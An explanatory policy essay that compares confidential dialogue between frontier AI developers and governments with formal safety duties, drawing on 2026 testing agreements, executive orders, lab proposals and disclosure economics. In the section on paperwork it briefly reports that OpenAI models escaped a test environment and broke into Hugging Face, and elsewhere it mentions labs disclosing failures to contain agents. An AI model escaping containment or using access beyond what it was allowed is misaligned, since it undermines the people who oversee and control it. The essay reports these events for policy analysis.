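# Dialogue between AI developers and governments as an alternative to formal safety requirements

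## What is being compared when people set dialogue against formal requirements?

Frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, usually learn before anyone else what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Governments want to know this early enough to act on it, and they have two broad ways of finding out. One is dialogue, a sustained, voluntary and mostly confidential exchange with developers that can include briefings, shared test results and early access to models. The other is formal requirements, which are legal duties to follow or document a safety procedure, such as reporting incidents or undergoing an audit. Some companies, officials and policy writers believe that dialogue does more for public safety than formal requirements do.

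Five organisations recur in the debate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its official name changed in the autumn of 2026 because, according to the Department of Commerce, an executive order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The unit's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists its assessments under the old acronym. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, tests models before and after release, using access that developers give voluntarily. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director decides which models count as "covered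 frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal networks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in May 2026 were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### From an informal briefing to a licence

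Most real arrangements fall between a private conversation and a licensing regime. Eight common types can be ordered roughly by how far the law binds the developer. They also differ in who controls the information and what a company risks by saying no.

| Arrangement | Who decides what comes out | Who can check it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal briefing | The developer | Nobody, unless the developer offers evidence | No briefing takes place |
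| Standing information-sharing agreement | The developer, within agreed subjects | Other participants, against their own findings | Loss of trust, and perhaps of other participants' information |
| Voluntary testing access | The developer picks the model; the testers pick the tests | Government testers, on the version they receive | No test, and possibly political pressure |
| Public commitment | The developer, when it words the promise | Anyone, mostly from what the developer publishes | Bad publicity |
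| Disclosure law | The legislature sets the subjects; the developer writes the text | The authority and the public, from the documents | A fine or a court order |
| Required procedure | The legislature or a regulator | The authority, from records and inspections | A penalty or an order to comply |
| Outside audit | The auditor, within the scope the law sets | The auditor, from internal records | A penalty or an adverse finding |
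| Licence | The licensing authority | The authority, before release | No lawful release |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives an example of loosely structured dialogue, in which a developer briefs an agency on a novel capability, an emerging threat or early results from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), and the two work out what is useful to share. A standing agreement, such as the one the Forum's members signed in March 2025, has more structure. It covers flaws that attackers could exploit in a model, threats of unauthorised access or tampering, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. So far the members share with one another, and the Forum is still exploring sharing with governments.

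Testing access lets officials examine models themselves. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow pre-deployment testing, in which people outside the company test a model before its release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because a model's refusals reveal little about what it could do if someone bypassed them. Evaluators from several agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. The company still decides what to do with the results, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements".

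Testers need money and staff as well as permission. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British institute lists more than 100 technical staff. Permission can also lapse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. By their account, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for British testing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic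 faced a legal penalty, because neither had a legal duty to submit its models.

A voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, reaches a wider audience than a confidential test. Outsiders can hold the company to its promise, though often only with evidence that the company supplies. ABC News reports that when President Trump asked leading developers in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, his administration did not say how it would monitor them. Voluntary commitments may still have indirect legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to confirm that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

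Under a disclosure law, the legislature chooses what developers must disclose. It might require a developer to publish its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and the European Union have all passed AI laws with disclosure duties. A law that requires a procedure goes further, because the company must carry out the test or control as well as describe it. Somebody then has to define the procedure in advance, which is awkward for AI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a British testing law, which the responsible minister has declined to rule out, would have to specify whether evaluators examine the model alone or an agent equipped with tools, passwords and network access. Testers working under a voluntary agreement can decide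 this differently for each model.

An audit duty lets an independent examiner compare the company's internal records with its public account. A licensing requirement makes release unlawful until an authority agrees to it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models.

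Officials can learn more from voluntary cooperation than from a legal requirement. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards removed shows the government far more than one that publishes a framework to comply with a disclosure law. But the developer can end that voluntary access next year if its managers change their minds, whereas publishing the framework is a legal obligation.

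The distinction between voluntary and compulsory is also less clear when the government holds unrelated powers over developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's review process as voluntary and short of licensing, but suggests that Congress examine how the administration's separate decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a model affects companies' compliance. Developers will presumably consider that decision when choosing whether to volunteer.

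### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people on both sides of the debate treat as one when they speak of "telling the government": information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments continuously exchange information to prevent harm. This exchange depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting happens after something goes wrong. If the event meets defined criteria, the company notifies a designated authority within a set time, usually because a law or order requires it. The information flows one way, and its purpose is oversight. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, often under pressure and with incomplete facts. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, and government agencies join in serious cases.

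In the terms used here, sharing is mostly part of dialogue and reporting is mostly part of formal requirements, although a company can also report voluntarily. Response is part of neither, since a company may fully comply with a reporting law by sending its notice to an office where nobody is able to help. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to act.

The Forum also argues, more contentiously, that the law should keep sharing groups separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will share less if taking part can trigger a reporting duty. It would leave many near misses, false alarms and early warning signs to voluntary channels, on the grounds that broad reporting rules bury serious cases under trivial ones. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties, and the brief includes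 no estimate of how much the fear of penalties reduces sharing. The Forum does report that the first year of sharing among members led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it describes none of them. The three-way distinction is useful even to those who disagree with the Forum about where the reporting threshold should lie.

### One finding under two regimes

Suppose a developer is three months from releasing a model. During an internal test, the model finds an unknown flaw in software that controls pumps at water utilities and writes a working attack on it, all without human help. None of the company's earlier models could do this. The case is invented, but the American arrangements of 2026 show fairly well how it might unfold under dialogue.

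On the first day, only the company's staff know about the result. Its managers decide whether to tell anyone else, and whom. If they call CAISI, government testers can try to reproduce the result, perhaps within days. The managers may also ask, under the executive order, whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen to receive it ahead of general release. The firm that makes the pump software may hear about the result so that it can write a patch. Rival developers may hear through the Forum's agreement and check their own models for the same skill, but the public probably hears nothing.

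The main attraction of this arrangement is that all this can happen long before the model has harmed anybody. The software maker can repair its product, CISA can help utilities prepare, and officials can warn and persuade, but only the company decides whether to delay the release, add safeguards or go ahead as planned. People outside government also can't easily judge whether officials assessed the model well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation to catch errors. A biological finding would take a different path because the order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, though CAISI's own remit includes biosecurity and chemical weapons. And if the company's managers call no one, officials may never learn that there was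 a finding to ask about.

A law might require the same company to publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and admit an outside auditor once a year. Its staff would then have to run the tests listed in the framework, record the results and apply the safeguards it prescribes for this kind of model. Whether the authority would hear about the pump attack straight away depends on how the law defines an incident. The model has attacked nothing outside a test, so a narrow definition would not require a report. The authority might then learn of the skill only from a document the company publishes at release, and the auditor might come across it months later.

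The managers can no longer do nothing, however. The authority can seek a penalty if they skip a prescribed safeguard or misdescribe the test, and the public can read at least part of their account. If a licence is also required, the company must give the authority its evidence before release, and the authority may refuse. Every developer then has to wait for a decision, including those whose models pose no such danger, and the quality of that decision depends on how well the authority can judge the evidence.

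### What "serves safety better" could mean

Someone who claims that dialogue serves safety better than formal requirements, or the reverse, could have any of four results in mind: that people find risks earlier, that somebody fixes them, that dangerous models stay unreleased, or that the public can hold companies and officials to account. People often mistake evidence of one result for evidence of another.

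Earlier discovery means that someone able to act learns of a danger sooner than they otherwise would have. The number of tests completed does not establish this. NIST reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, which shows that developers grant access and that testers use it. Evidence of earlier discovery would be a case in which testers found something the company had missed, or in which a warning reached the makers of vulnerable software in time. Fixes need separate evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, but that does not show how many the developers fixed, or whether they did so before release.

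Stopped releases are the hardest of the four to observe. A company that postpones a model after a confidential warning leaves no public trace, so dialogue may stop more releases than outsiders can see. Outsiders also wouldn't see the warnings that companies ignored. A legal power to block a release is easier to observe, but we can infer little from its existence about whether officials would use it on the right models.

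Public accountability depends on whether people outside the exchange, such as legislators, courts, researchers and the voters who bear the risk, can find out what the company and the government knew and what each did about it. ABC News draws a comparison with cars, which American government researchers crash-test before sharing the data with the public and setting national standards. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. A disclosure law would do better on this measure almost by definition, even if it revealed only dangers that testers had already found.

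The four results can also conflict. A promise of confidentiality can persuade a developer to tell CAISI about the pump attack in the first week, but it may also keep the towns that run the pumps from ever learning how long officials knew. If a law forced the developer to publish the details before the software maker had a patch, the towns would be better informed, but their water supply would be easier to attack.

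## What are the arguments for relying on dialogue, and the replies?

A supporter of dialogue would tell the software maker about the pump attack before telling the towns. Some supporters go further and would exempt companies that work confidentially with the federal government from state safety laws. OpenAI proposed this twice in 2025. In March, when the White House was gathering ideas for its AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, suggested that developers cooperate with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Developers would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state laws on frontier model security, though he acknowledged that only Congress could override those laws.

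Lehane (2025) made a narrower version of this argument in California, where legislators were considering SB 53, a bill requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. In an August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or if it had signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds objected in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that CAISI agreements are often custom arrangements for particular tests, and that the European code makes public disclosure optional, while SB 53 would require it. Newsom signed the bill that September.

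Whether such a swap would make anyone safer depends on why dialogue might work better than a legal duty. Defenders of dialogue give five main reasons, but several support something other than what OpenAI requested.

### Models change faster than laws

Legislators have already written AI rules that new models made outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points to legal thresholds drafted before developers began building "reasoning" models, which gain much of their skill in a later stage of training. Many of those thresholds would not have covered the new models, even though these were plainly at the frontier. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so even the word "model" is an unstable basis for a statute. Ball doubts that a government regulator would keep up, because agencies adopt new technology slowly and Congress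 underfunds even work that both parties support, such as enforcing export controls on AI chips.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (American Enterprise Institute), doubts that anybody could certify a model as safe. He argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and a nearly infinite range of inputs, and even its developer cannot predict all its failures. He would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits to punish them when they fail, with industry standards emerging from the results. His example is Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 the company found in its own tests that Mythos could discover and exploit software flaws. Without any legal order to do so, it held the model back from the public and gave access to a small group of companies so that they could strengthen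 their defences.

Mythos is good evidence that a developer can act responsibly when it has a reputation to protect, but it is one decision by one company. Lyons's point about uncertainty applies equally to voluntary testing, since a developer's freedom to refuse a test does not help a CAISI evaluator understand the model. Lawsuits come after the harm, which is a serious drawback if the harm is an epidemic. Ball has his own doubts about the courts, because most injury claims end in dismissal or settlement and so set no precedent, and only about half the money awarded reaches the victims.

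The need for speed may justify leaving details out of a statute without justifying the absence of a duty. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes tests that a specialist body would revise perhaps every quarter. Just Security, a law and policy publication, considers cyber capability already testable enough to support a legal threshold, and less contested than a model's ability to help build a biological weapon. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once found the argument from speed persuasive. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

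### Candour and the fear of enforcement

Companies might tell officials more if the officials couldn't punish them. Ball describes the problem as one of trust. Developers need to exchange sensitive safety information, but sharing it directly with rivals could expose them to antitrust investigations, and sharing it with a regulator could give that regulator or another agency evidence against them. He thinks a neutral private body would be a better go-between.

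Germany's government decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, built at first around two existing authorities that both have enforcement powers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns that a developer might hesitate to share an unreleased model with such an institute, because one of those authorities could use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act against the company. LawAI suggests that the institute pass on only general findings that do not concern a particular developer.

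Ball himself proposes a bargain over liability. The government would authorise several private bodies to examine developers, and developers could choose whether to take part. If a body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, under government supervision. This goes beyond dialogue, because a company that opts in has to satisfy an examiner. But a company that expects few lawsuits has little reason to join, and a body that depends on attracting developers may be too lenient with them. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it.

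The main weakness of relying on candour is that the developer still chooses what to reveal. Fear of regulators is only one reason to stay quiet. Kendrea Beers of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that companies may hide new capabilities from competitors and hesitate to report harmful incidents to protect their reputations. A promise not to prosecute addresses neither motive. Officials then have trouble telling a company with no problems from one that doesn't report them, a difficulty economists have modelled formally.

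Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said in August 2026 that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British institute had just disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Arnold wanted mandatory incident reporting and a power to investigate. This is compatible with LawAI's advice to Germany, because a government can have enforcers and keep its testers separate from them.

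### Knowledge that officials cannot publish

Some of the information testers need is secret. In his letter to Newsom, Lehane argued that a state cannot carry out reviews that require sensitive information and national security expertise. Beers writes that, at the federal level, the National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CAISI and the national laboratories can use classified data to judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Intelligence agencies also know how foreign states steal technology, which developers need to understand to protect their models.

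Dialogue can be kept secret, unlike a published rule. This is an advantage because a public checklist of the knowledge a weapon-maker lacks would help the weapon-maker. But the need for secrecy only affects who should run the test, and doesn't settle whether the developer should be free to decline it. OpenAI came to accept this distinction. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposed that the most capable models undergo a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment to do it.

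Beers treats government expertise as a complement to companies' promises. She favours measures that agencies can take now, without comprehensive legislation, but says Congress may have to compel disclosure if companies do not volunteer it. She thinks the public should be able to see how a developer intends its models to behave, whether it follows its own safety framework, and who has access to the most powerful capabilities. She would have a body such as CAISI receive more sensitive findings and pass them to agencies able to act on them.

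Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how officials use their discretion under the unpublished testing framework, which the administration finished in early August 2026. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Conner argues that without public rules, nobody outside the government could tell if it had.

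### Paperwork and the people who do it

Time that safety engineers spend on compliance documents is time they can't spend on safety engineering. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned in July that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources that developers, especially small ones, could better use for safety. Ball complains that more paperwork postpones the question of what responsible use of AI looks like.

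Neither Lehane nor Ball is objecting to safety procedures for frontier models. Lehane objects to the variety of state laws, which a single national law would fix, and in the same article he endorses published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Ball objects to rules such as Colorado's AI law, which require businesses to assess their uses of AI in advance, and he would prefer that regulators set objective, quantitative standards. Neither gives a figure for the staff time compliance takes, so the size of the problem is unknown. Confidential briefings and test access also take staff time, presumably from many of the same people.

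OpenAI's experience suggests that the larger burden comes from the safeguards themselves. In July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then tightened its controls. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the new safeguards needed substantial engineering work and computing power and had delayed its research. A company would face the same burden whether it acted because of a statute or because of a private conversation with CAISI.

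### Which firms gain

Lyons argues that requiring approval before release would entrench the largest developers because they can absorb the expense more easily than start-ups. He notes that economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. OpenAI made a similar case for exempting small developers in its letter to Newsom, which argued against state duties, writing that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established firms, though he conceded that the protections might also be necessary.

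Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. SB 53 requires a published framework only from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Ball worries less about technology companies than about other industries, because lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies might press a central regulator to slow down AI products that compete with them.

Confidential talks are also biased towards large firms, which already employ the lawyers, security specialists and former officials who know whom to call. Start-ups cannot look up an understanding between a rival and an agency the way they can look up a statute. On the day President Trump signed the June 2026 order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that voluntary review against classified benchmarks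 could become a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents. Stout nonetheless supported the order's rejection of mandatory licensing.

Access that depends on personal relationships is also easily lost when officials change. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic.

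### When the two sides disagree

Officials and developers can talk for months and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models. By its own account, it had tested them with government officials and received assurances. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic found the order too complex to enforce user by user and shut the models down for everyone. It then negotiated privately with the White House until the department lifted the controls. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July.

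In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño calls this a licensing system in disguise. He also dislikes formal approval, but says the Food and Drug Administration at least has to give technical reasons that a company can contest, whereas Anthropic had no comparable standard to meet and no route of appeal. He wants Congress to set clear limits on what the executive may do. Conner, writing for a progressive think tank, also wants Congress to act. He would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball concluded that even the administration did not know what a developer would have to do to satisfy it. According to SmarterX's summary, he proposes that government-certified auditors check each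 developer against its own safety framework.

Conner infers that OpenAI delayed its launch because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, although OpenAI described the delay as part of its continuing engagement with the government. Either way, the voluntary process had no agreed way to settle the dispute with Anthropic, so the government settled it with a power designed for another purpose. If officials had lacked that power, Anthropic could have released the models over their objections.

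### The heads of the leading labs ask for regulation

Within about five weeks in June and July 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published proposals for outside control of frontier AI. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes this as the first time all three had agreed in writing that such control was needed. The proposals differ most on whether anyone could stop a model's release. The article by OpenAI's Sam Altman in the *Financial Times*, which SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises, was the least specific about enforcement.

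| Proposal | Who would set or apply the tests | Would developers have to take part? | Could anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A federal agency or authorised private evaluators | Yes, above a threshold of computing power | Yes, the government |
| OpenAI blueprint, June | CAISI | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | No, CAISI would only recommend changes |
| Altman, July | A US-led international forum | Those wanting access to the technology would have to follow the rules | Not specified |
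| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Yes, once passing became a condition of US release |

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that the heads of the other major labs agreed at a high level, and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after his essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

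These proposals make it hard to maintain that the leading developers simply prefer dialogue. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that the world needs more than voluntary commitments, which differs sharply from Lehane's position in March 2025. Anthropic never fitted that description well, since it supported SB 53 before it became law. But opposition to regulation remained. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thought Hassabis's plan better than direct government regulation, but in August he attacked the idea of a regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He warned that models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraint (Fortune, 2026).

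The companies were also asking for rules that suited them. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline, and would have Congress override state laws on the same risks. It therefore keeps part of the swap that Lehane proposed in 2025, but replaces the voluntary partnership with a federal statute. The blueprint would require developers to report incidents involving deployed models, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in a month later, which began inside a test. OpenAI's August request to California went further on this point.

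Hassabis's plan starts with voluntary testing, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio responded that it needs independent audits and a precise timetable for making the testing mandatory. FINRA's record is some reason for caution about a body that the industry pays for. Kahn cites a consultancy, SLCG, which found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokerages as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), commentators at Brookings had already urged governments to include civil society in any standards process that the companies helped design.

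The timing makes the executives' motives harder to judge. By mid-July the federal government had intervened twice against new models, so developers were choosing between rules they could plan for and orders they could not predict, rather than between friendly conversation and regulation. In July, Lehane complained about both "an undefined federal process" and the patchwork of state laws. A company could share that complaint and still believe that confidential testing finds more dangers than any statute would. In September the administration itself went back to asking developers for a voluntary pact.

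## What does theory say a government can learn from a company that chooses what to tell it?

Economists have studied versions of this question since the early 1980s, usually in the context of company managers and investors. How much the listener learns depends mainly on whether anyone can check the claim. If officials have only a developer's word, they learn a lot when both sides want roughly the same government response, and little otherwise. If the developer can prove what it tells them, officials can sometimes also learn from what it doesn't say.

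### Talk that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an expert who knows the truth and a decision-maker who doesn't. The expert can send any message without penalty, and nobody can verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. The decision-maker then acts on the message. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two want different actions, the expert reports only a range in which the truth lies.

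Suppose the expert is a developer reporting on a new AI model. The true risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants an accurate estimate, and its loss is the square of its error. The developer wants the estimate to be lower than the truth by a fixed amount b, perhaps because worried officials would ask for delays. Let b be 0.1. If officials believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. Officials would anticipate this and add 0.1 to every report. The developer would then understate the risk by more, and soon officials could learn nothing from the figures.

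The developer can still send one of two rough messages, "low" for a risk below 0.7 or "high" for a risk above it. Officials estimate the risk as the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A developer whose true risk is 0.65 wants an estimate of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it reports "low". At a true risk of 0.75 it wants an estimate of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it reports "high". At exactly 0.7 it is indifferent. The developer never gains by lying, so officials can believe both messages. Hearing them reduces the variance of the risk from 0.083 to an average of 0.031.

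*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the general formulas for an expert who wants the estimate too high. By symmetry, they also apply to a developer who wants it too low. An expert with bias b can credibly use k different messages only if b is below 1/(2k(k − 1)). The remaining variance is then 1/(12k²) + b²(k² − 1)/3.

| Gap between the two sides (b) | Credible messages | Dividing lines | Remaining variance |
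|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | None needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | None | 0.083 |

A developer's warning is more informative than its reassurance. At b = 0.1, a report of "high" leaves a variance of 0.0075, while "low" leaves 0.041. The gap may change with circumstances. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who likes running a large division and whose reports on local conditions become less believable when demand forecasts are good. Officials might similarly discount a developer's reassurance just before a lucrative launch.

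The developer also loses from its own lack of credibility. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that the expert's expected loss in this setting is the remaining variance plus b². At b = 0.1, this loss is 0.041, and it would fall to 0.010 if the developer could commit in advance to telling the whole truth. A company might therefore support a law that made its reports believable, even though it would sometimes regret having to obey it.

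All this assumes that the developer wants officials to be slightly too relaxed, which is plausible for a company that would suffer from an attack nobody had prepared for. If a developer wanted officials to have the lowest possible estimate of a risk whatever the truth, nothing it said about that risk alone would be informative, but it might still make credible comparisons between risks. In an example of Wolitzky's, a seller who only wants to make a sale can credibly tell a buyer which of two goods is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer that always wants less scrutiny could similarly tell CAISI whether its cyber or its biological results deserve attention first, so long as it doesn't care which ones officials examine. Wolitzky cautions that such honesty may be fragile, since even a slight private preference between the two options could determine the answer.

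### Evidence that a company can show or withhold

Besides talking, developers can often hand over test logs or let officials rerun an attack. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed information that its holder can withhold but can't falsify. They reached a much more hopeful result, known as unravelling.

Suppose many developers each hold a verifiable risk score, again spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they all kept quiet, officials would assume the average, 0.5, for each of them, so every developer with a lower score would gain by showing it. The silent developers would then average 0.75, so those scoring between 0.5 and 0.75 would show their scores too. This continues, without any law requiring disclosure, until only the developer with the highest score has no reason to speak, and officials correctly treat silence as bad news.

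Unravelling breaks down if officials don't know which developers have a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or doesn't know. Suppose three quarters of developers have run a risk test, and officials can't tell which ones. Developers with risk scores above two thirds will then stay silent. Half of the silent developers never ran the test and have an average risk of 0.5, while the other half are hiding scores that average 0.83. The officials' best estimate for any silent developer is therefore 0.67, even if its true score is 0.95.

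Disclosure improves only slowly as more developers test voluntarily. If 96% of developers ran the test, those scoring above 0.83 could still hide among the few that hadn't. A legal duty to run the test removes the innocent explanation for silence and so restores unravelling. The developer also has to keep records, or it could claim that the test never took place. On this reasoning, a legislature that wants disclosure should first require the test, because companies with good results will then publish them and expose the others.

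A company's silence may have other innocent explanations. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), the cost of disclosure varies and outsiders cannot see it, so silence might reflect a high cost rather than a bad result. An AI developer could cite trade secrets, or the danger that criminals would learn from its findings. Those reasons are sometimes genuine, but *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes how companies can also use them to avoid accountability, and recommends designing disclosure rules to account for this. Leaks don't reliably solve the problem. Schaefer (2022) finds that a greater chance of leaks makes bad news harder to hide, but also makes a company look better if it stays silent and nothing leaks.

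What AI companies publish looks more like Dye's partial silence than complete unravelling. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compared 13 companies and found that they disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and that none discloses its safeguards in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Capability results help sell the product. Similarly, before nutrition labels became compulsory, makers of healthier foods disclosed nutrition information while makers of less healthy ones often didn't, according to research reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026).

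### When owning up pays

A developer that has found a fault also has to consider what reporting it would cost. Let R be the cost of the remedy, p the chance that somebody later discovers the fault, and F the penalty for having hidden it. A developer that reports the fault pays R. One that hides it pays nothing if nobody finds out, and R plus F if somebody does. On money alone, disclosure pays when

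R < p(R + F).

With R at 10 and F at 50, the chance of discovery must exceed 1/6. If F is only 5, it must exceed 2/3. With no penalty, a developer gains nothing by disclosing, since at worst it will have to fix the hidden fault later. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, F consists of lost reputation, lost contracts and angry officials. These might matter a lot to a company whose customers care about safety and very little to others.

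An alarming result from an internal test has no victim to complain about it, so p, the chance that a concealed result is discovered, may be very low. At p = 0.05, the penalty would have to exceed 190 to make it worthwhile for a company to disclose a result whose remedy costs 10. If the remedy is to delay the company's best product by several months, an adequate fine could be too large for any legislature to enact. Record-keeping, audits and protection for whistleblowers raise p instead, and may be easier to pass.

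A safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a company from some penalties if it meets stated conditions, can reduce what a company pays when it reports its own fault. Suppose a company that reports must still pay a penalty D. It will report only if R + D < p(R + F). If D is the full 50, it will never report. Halving D lowers the chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile to 7/12, and waiving D lowers it back to 1/6. But the government must keep the penalty for companies that hide faults, because without it they would have no reason to report.

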